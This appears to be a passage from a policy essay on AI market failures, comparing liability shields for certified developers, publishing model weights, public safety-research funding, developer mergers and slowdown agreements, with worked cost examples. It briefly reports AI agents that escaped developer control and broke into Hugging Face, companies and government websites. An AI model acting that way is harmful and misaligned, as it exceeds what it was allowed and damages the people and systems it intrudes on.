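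Developers have readily adopted safety methods that also improve their products, such as training on people's ratings of a model's answers. They seem slower to adopt practices that bring in no business. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 25% for how it explains its governance to the public, because its framework did not say clearly which bodies were involved. This is weak evidence, since the score measures openness about safety rather than the use of safety methods. Seat belts are a clearer case. Volvo introduced the three-point belt in 1959 and let other carmakers use the design for free, but shoulder belts became standard in American cars only when a federal rule required them in 1968.

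There is some recent evidence on the fourth question. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after Dario Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, OpenAI also pledged to slow down and paused training of its most capable models. It did this without a law or a fine, as one would expect in a stag hunt, where each developer wants to wait if its rivals will. But OpenAI also had other reasons to pause, since AI companies were disclosing new break-ins by their agents that month and Florida was trying to bar it from developing new models without independent safeguards. A better test would be whether OpenAI stayed paused if a rival went back to full speed.

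These observations don't show which market failure matters most. Governments that have to act now can ask whether a policy would still make sense if their preferred diagnosis were wrong.

### A liability shield in return for certification

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that governments license private organisations to certify AI developers. A developer that chose to join would have to meet a certifier's safety and security standards and pass regular audits. In return, victims could not sue it when a customer misused its model. This protection would not cover recklessness, deceit or gross negligence, or harm from an AI system that escaped the developer's control, like the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Certifiers would compete for business. If one was careless, the government could revoke its licence, and every developer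 it had certified would lose the protection.

Ball argues that AI will become a platform for almost everything people do, like electricity or the telephone network. People who lose money to telephone fraud cannot sue the phone company, and Ball thinks making AI developers pay for all misuse would be like charging them for "the negative externalities of civilization itself". Lawsuits are also an expensive way to compensate people. By the estimates Ball cites, about half the money reaches the victims, compared with 85% under the American compensation scheme for vaccine injuries.

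A developer can train its model to refuse many dangerous requests, and liability gives it a reason to do so. This weakens the comparison with a phone company, which cannot design its network to carry only honest calls.

Ball's proposal works best where lawsuits are ineffective. In the payment network example, an accident does $4 billion of harm to other people and costs the developer $1 billion, and each round of testing costs $30 million. If victims recover only a quarter of their losses, the developer tests twice and expects total costs of $140 million, including damages. Suppose a certifier offers developers a shield from damages if they test three times. The developer would then spend $90 million on testing and expect to lose $30 million of business. It would join because the total of $120 million is lower, and the extra round of testing would leave society $20 million better off.

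But a developer won't join a voluntary scheme if meeting its standard costs more than the shield is worth. If the certifier required a fourth round, the developer's expected costs would be $145 million, so it would stay out. It would be worse if a competing certifier required only one round, because the developer could then join for an expected $90 million and society would be $70 million worse off than without the scheme. Ball includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom, but they depend on officials noticing that a certifier is lenient before an accident happens.

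Someone who thinks hidden information is the main failure therefore has the best reason to support the proposal, since a certifier can see what customers cannot, while someone more concerned about harm to others has good reason to oppose it. Ball would consider ending the shield for large incidents, such as those causing more than $500 million in damage. That would preserve some deterrence against disasters, but the shield would still remove liability for the smaller harms that developers can pay for. But liability for everyday misuse is also the most likely to make a developer withhold useful answers.

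The proposal would do less about the other two failures. Certifiers could help spread safety methods by passing along safety information that antitrust law might stop developers from sharing directly with each other. But a developer that wanted to race could decline to join, and certification would not limit its speed.

Lawmakers have mostly kept the verification and dropped the liability protection. A 2025 California bill included some protection but did not pass, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The version signed in 2026 makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit and forbids approved verifiers to accept payment that depends on their findings. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that OpenAI supported the law and a companion bill that will bar unregistered auditors starting in 2029. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group,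 objected that California was creating its own system while national and international standards were still developing.

The FRONTIER Act, which grew out of Obernolte and Trahan's June draft, would require verification of the largest developers. These are companies with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), they would need precautions adequate to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier would therefore have to count harm to the public, which a developer has little reason to do. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers this approach to writing technical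 standards into law, because verifiers can change their methods as models change.

The bill's text (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) makes verifiers immune from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe. This weakens their reason to be thorough, though less than it might seem, because no verifier could pay for a $1 trillion disaster anyway. The summary lists no similar protection for developers, and the bill preserves generally applicable state laws, so victims could still sue a developer for ordinary negligence.

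Illinois's SB 3444 would instead shield developers from liability without requiring certification. The shield would apply when their models kill or seriously injure at least 100people, or do more than $1 billion of property damage. Tolomia (2026) explains in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits* that a developer would qualify if it had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI backs the bill and Anthropic opposes it (Fortune, 2026).

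In the earlier example of criminals who could use a model to cause $1 trillion of harm, negligence law gave a developer with $100 billion enough reason to spend $2 billion on testing. Under the Illinois bill, the developer would owe nothing unless a court found it reckless, so it would probably skip the testing. The public would gain little in return, since California already requires the largest developers to publish safety reports.

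### Publishing models and research

A developer can publish a model's weights, research on making models safer, or research on making them more capable. Publishing safety research is usually the easiest to defend, because it makes a public good available to everyone. The main exceptions are details that would help a criminal or an AI system evade a safeguard.

Publishing weights has benefits too. Outside researchers can study the model, and customers can test it. Ball adds that open models increase competition and spread the technology. But a developer often cannot monitor how people use a model on their own computers, and criminals can remove its safeguards, often with little computing power. In 2025 Ball thought the benefits of publishing even the most advanced models probably outweighed the added risk, but accepted that this could change. Now that AI agents have broken into real companies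 and government websites, the case for publishing the most capable models is weaker.

Nobody can recall published weights, which is a reason to wait even when publication looks worthwhile. Suppose publishing a model would bring the public $4 billion of benefits, but there is a 3% chance that it has an undiscovered ability that would cause $100 billion of expected harm. Publishing now is worth $1 billion on average. Waiting six months would reveal whether the ability exists but lose $1 billion of the benefits. The developer could then publish only if the ability is absent, which gives a 97% chance of gaining $3 billion, or about $2.9 billion on average.

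A developer that doesn't pay for misuse of its model has too little reason to delay publishing it. Someone concerned about harm to others would therefore want the developer to test the model with its safeguards removed before publishing, since criminals may use that version. Monitoring built into AI chips could in principle catch misuse after publication, but Ball objects that it would create a security weakness in every chip and perhaps let the government watch all AI computing.

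The effect of publishing on a race depends on who publishes. In Gan's model, the contest ends if every developer publishes its capability research at once. Weil warns that when one developer publishes, laggards can catch up and the leaders may hurry. Suppose the leader is 12 months ahead of a second developer and 24 months ahead of a third. Gan's formula for the contest gives the leader a 64% chance of winning the commercial prize. If the second developer publishes everything it knows and the third catches up with it, the leader's chance falls to 55%. Another month's lead would then add 1.9 percentage points to that chance instead of 1.7. This gives the leader more reason to hurry, as Weil warns, but the effect in this example is small.

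If every American developer published its research, the drawback would be larger, because a Chinese developer could use all of it while keeping its own research private. The Chinese developer would then be the only one with a secret lead. Using publication to end the race would therefore require an international agreement. If the agreement failed, the developers could not take back what they had published.

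Most of the benefits of publishing model weights do not require unrestricted publication. A developer can let approved researchers study its most capable models and publish the weights of older ones that are well behind the leading models. This would suit those who want more safety research or better information, with less risk to everyone else.

### Public money with no rule on speed

All four explanations give some reason to fund safety research. They differ on how much it would achieve if the government did nothing else.

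The case for public funding of safety research is strongest under the public goods explanation, because developers will underfund research that rivals can copy. Funding also helps with harm to others if it makes precautions cheaper. Suppose public research halves the cost of each round of testing in the payment network example, to $15 million. A developer that doesn't pay for harm to others would test twice instead of once, because the second round would save it $20 million. Under strict liability it would test four times instead of three. Better tests would also make disclosure more useful and help developers that don't know how dangerous their own models are.

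Those who blame racing expect developers to use some of the extra safety to move faster. In Gan's model, doubling the productivity of safety research would cut the risk of catastrophe from 75% to 32% if developers kept to their old speed. Because they speed up, the risk falls only to 44%. That removes more than a quarter of the benefit, but the remaining benefit is still substantial.

Time is a more serious problem for a policy that relies only on funding. A new research group may need a year or two to hire staff and produce results, while the race in Gan's model lasts only 18 months. Some of the results would come too late to protect anyone unless something else slowed the developers.

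### More developers or fewer

Competition authorities usually prefer more competitors, because competition lowers prices and gives customers more choice. If racing causes much of the danger from AI, they may have to reconsider that preference. In Gan's model, going from three developers to two lowers the risk from 75% to 53%.

But shrinking the advantage of being first would reduce the risk slightly more. If a lead of a given length improved a developer's odds only half as much, the risk would fall to 49% with all three developers still competing. A government could try to shrink this advantage by banning long exclusive contracts and making it easy for customers to move their data to another provider, so that a later rival could still win them. However, easy switching might also let a new model attract customers faster, which would make short leads more valuable. It is uncertain which effect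 would be larger.

Other explanations give weaker reasons to prefer fewer developers. If the four developers in the deception detector example merged into two, each would gain $120 million instead of $60 million from the second stage of research, so each would be willing to pay the $100 million that stage costs. However, two companies would probably explore fewer ideas than four. A merged company could also pay more damages and would have more to lose in a disaster. But even a company worth $200 billion would ignore most of a $1 trillion loss to the public, and the California fire shows that a company without rivals can still be careless.

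Hidden information is a reason to keep several developers in the market. A regulator can compare their safety records, and if one has found a practical precaution, the others cannot easily claim that it is impossible. The regulator can also suspend one developer's model without cutting off every customer. If half the economy depended on a single company, officials might not dare to suspend its model.

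An agreement to slow down can reduce racing without the disadvantages of a merger. It can leave developers free to compete on price, and it can expire, whereas a merger is hard to undo. It would need an exception from antitrust law or a legal way around it. Someone who sees harm to others as the main market failure would also want the government to set the limit, because developers would choose one that suited their profits. The best policy therefore seems to be blocking mergers between leading developers and allowing a narrow agreement under official supervision. Under this policy, customers would still have several developers to choose from if racing turned out to matter little.

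The table summarises how each decision looks to someone who thinks that one failure matters most.

| Decision | Harm to others | Public good | Hidden information | Racing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shield certified developers from lawsuits | Against, unless lawsuits work badly | Weakly for, because certifiers can spread safety methods | For, if certifiers are strict | Little effect, because developers can stay out |
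| Publish the most capable models | Against, if criminals could use them | For access by researchers | For, because outsiders can test them | Against, unless everyone publishes |
| Fund safety research with no rule on speed | For, but developers may not use the results | Strongly for | For, especially better tests | For, but developers will speed up |
| Have fewer developers | Weakly for, because larger firms can pay more | Weakly for, because each gains more from research | Against, because regulators can compare less | For |
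| Allow an agreement to slow down | For, if the government sets the limit | Weakly for, because research has more time | For, if outsiders can check it | Strongly for |

All four explanations support funding safety research. They also support an agreement to slow down, as long as the government sets the limit and outsiders can check it. Whether the shield and the publication of the most capable models are good policies depends much more on which explanation is right.

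### When fixing one failure makes things worse

*The General Theory of Second Best* (Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster, 1956) showed that when a market has several failures and a government cannot fix all of them, fixing one does not necessarily make society better off. A standard example is a monopoly that pollutes. It charges too much, so people buy too little of its product. Breaking it up would lower the price and increase sales, but producing more would also increase pollution, which could do more harm than the lower price does good.

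Certification could have the same effect in AI. Suppose many companies would like to use an AI agent but cannot tell whether it is reliable. With an honest certificate, another 200,000 of them start using it, and each gains $5,000 a year, for a total of $1 billion. But each company's use also adds a one-in-100-million chance of a catastrophe that costs other people $1 trillion. That is $10,000 of expected harm per company, or $2 billion in all. The certificate solves the information problem but leaves society $1 billion worse off.

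If the developer also had to pay for this risk in advance, it would raise its price by about $10,000 per company. Companies that gained only $5,000 from the agent would not buy it, but those that gained more than $10,000 would. The certificate would then help companies find a product whose benefits exceeded its full cost.

Under this theory, a government may still have reason to act before it can fix every failure. In Gan's model, safety research removes much of the danger even without a speed limit. Before adopting a remedy, a government should ask how developers and customers will respond to it while the other failures remain. It should be most careful with remedies that increase the use or speed of AI, and can worry less about those that directly reduce the chance of an accident.

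### Remedies that strengthen or replace each other

Disclosure and liability are more effective together. Without liability, compulsory safety records might only embarrass a developer. In the payment network example, the developer tests only twice when victims recover a quarter of their losses. If the records helped victims prove their claims and recover three-quarters, an accident would cost the developer $4 billion in total, and a third round of testing would save it $40 million. That round costs $30 million, so the developer would run it.

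Verification and agreements to slow down depend on each other even more, because a limit is easy to break without inspections, and inspectors need a limit to enforce. Verification also complements a charge for risk, because a regulator that can see inside a company can estimate the risk better. A liability shield, however, weakens one remedy, lawsuits, to encourage another, audits. California's law and the federal bill avoid this by leaving developers open to lawsuits even after an audit.

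Public funding for safety research and a limit on speed are partly substitutes. In Gan's model, doubling the productivity of safety research lowers the risk by 31 percentage points when developers race, but by only about two points under a common rule, because the rule has already removed most of the danger. But in Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes firms more willing to keep to a slower pace, so funding could help bring about an agreement that would later reduce the need for some of it.

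A charge for risk and a common rule can also replace each other, since a large enough charge would slow developers as much as the rule would. The charge is better when the government can measure each developer's risk but does not know what slowing down would cost. If the government cannot measure the risk but can see how developers use their computing power, the rule is better. When a developer can pay for the damage an accident causes, ordinary liability can replace much of the detailed regulation.
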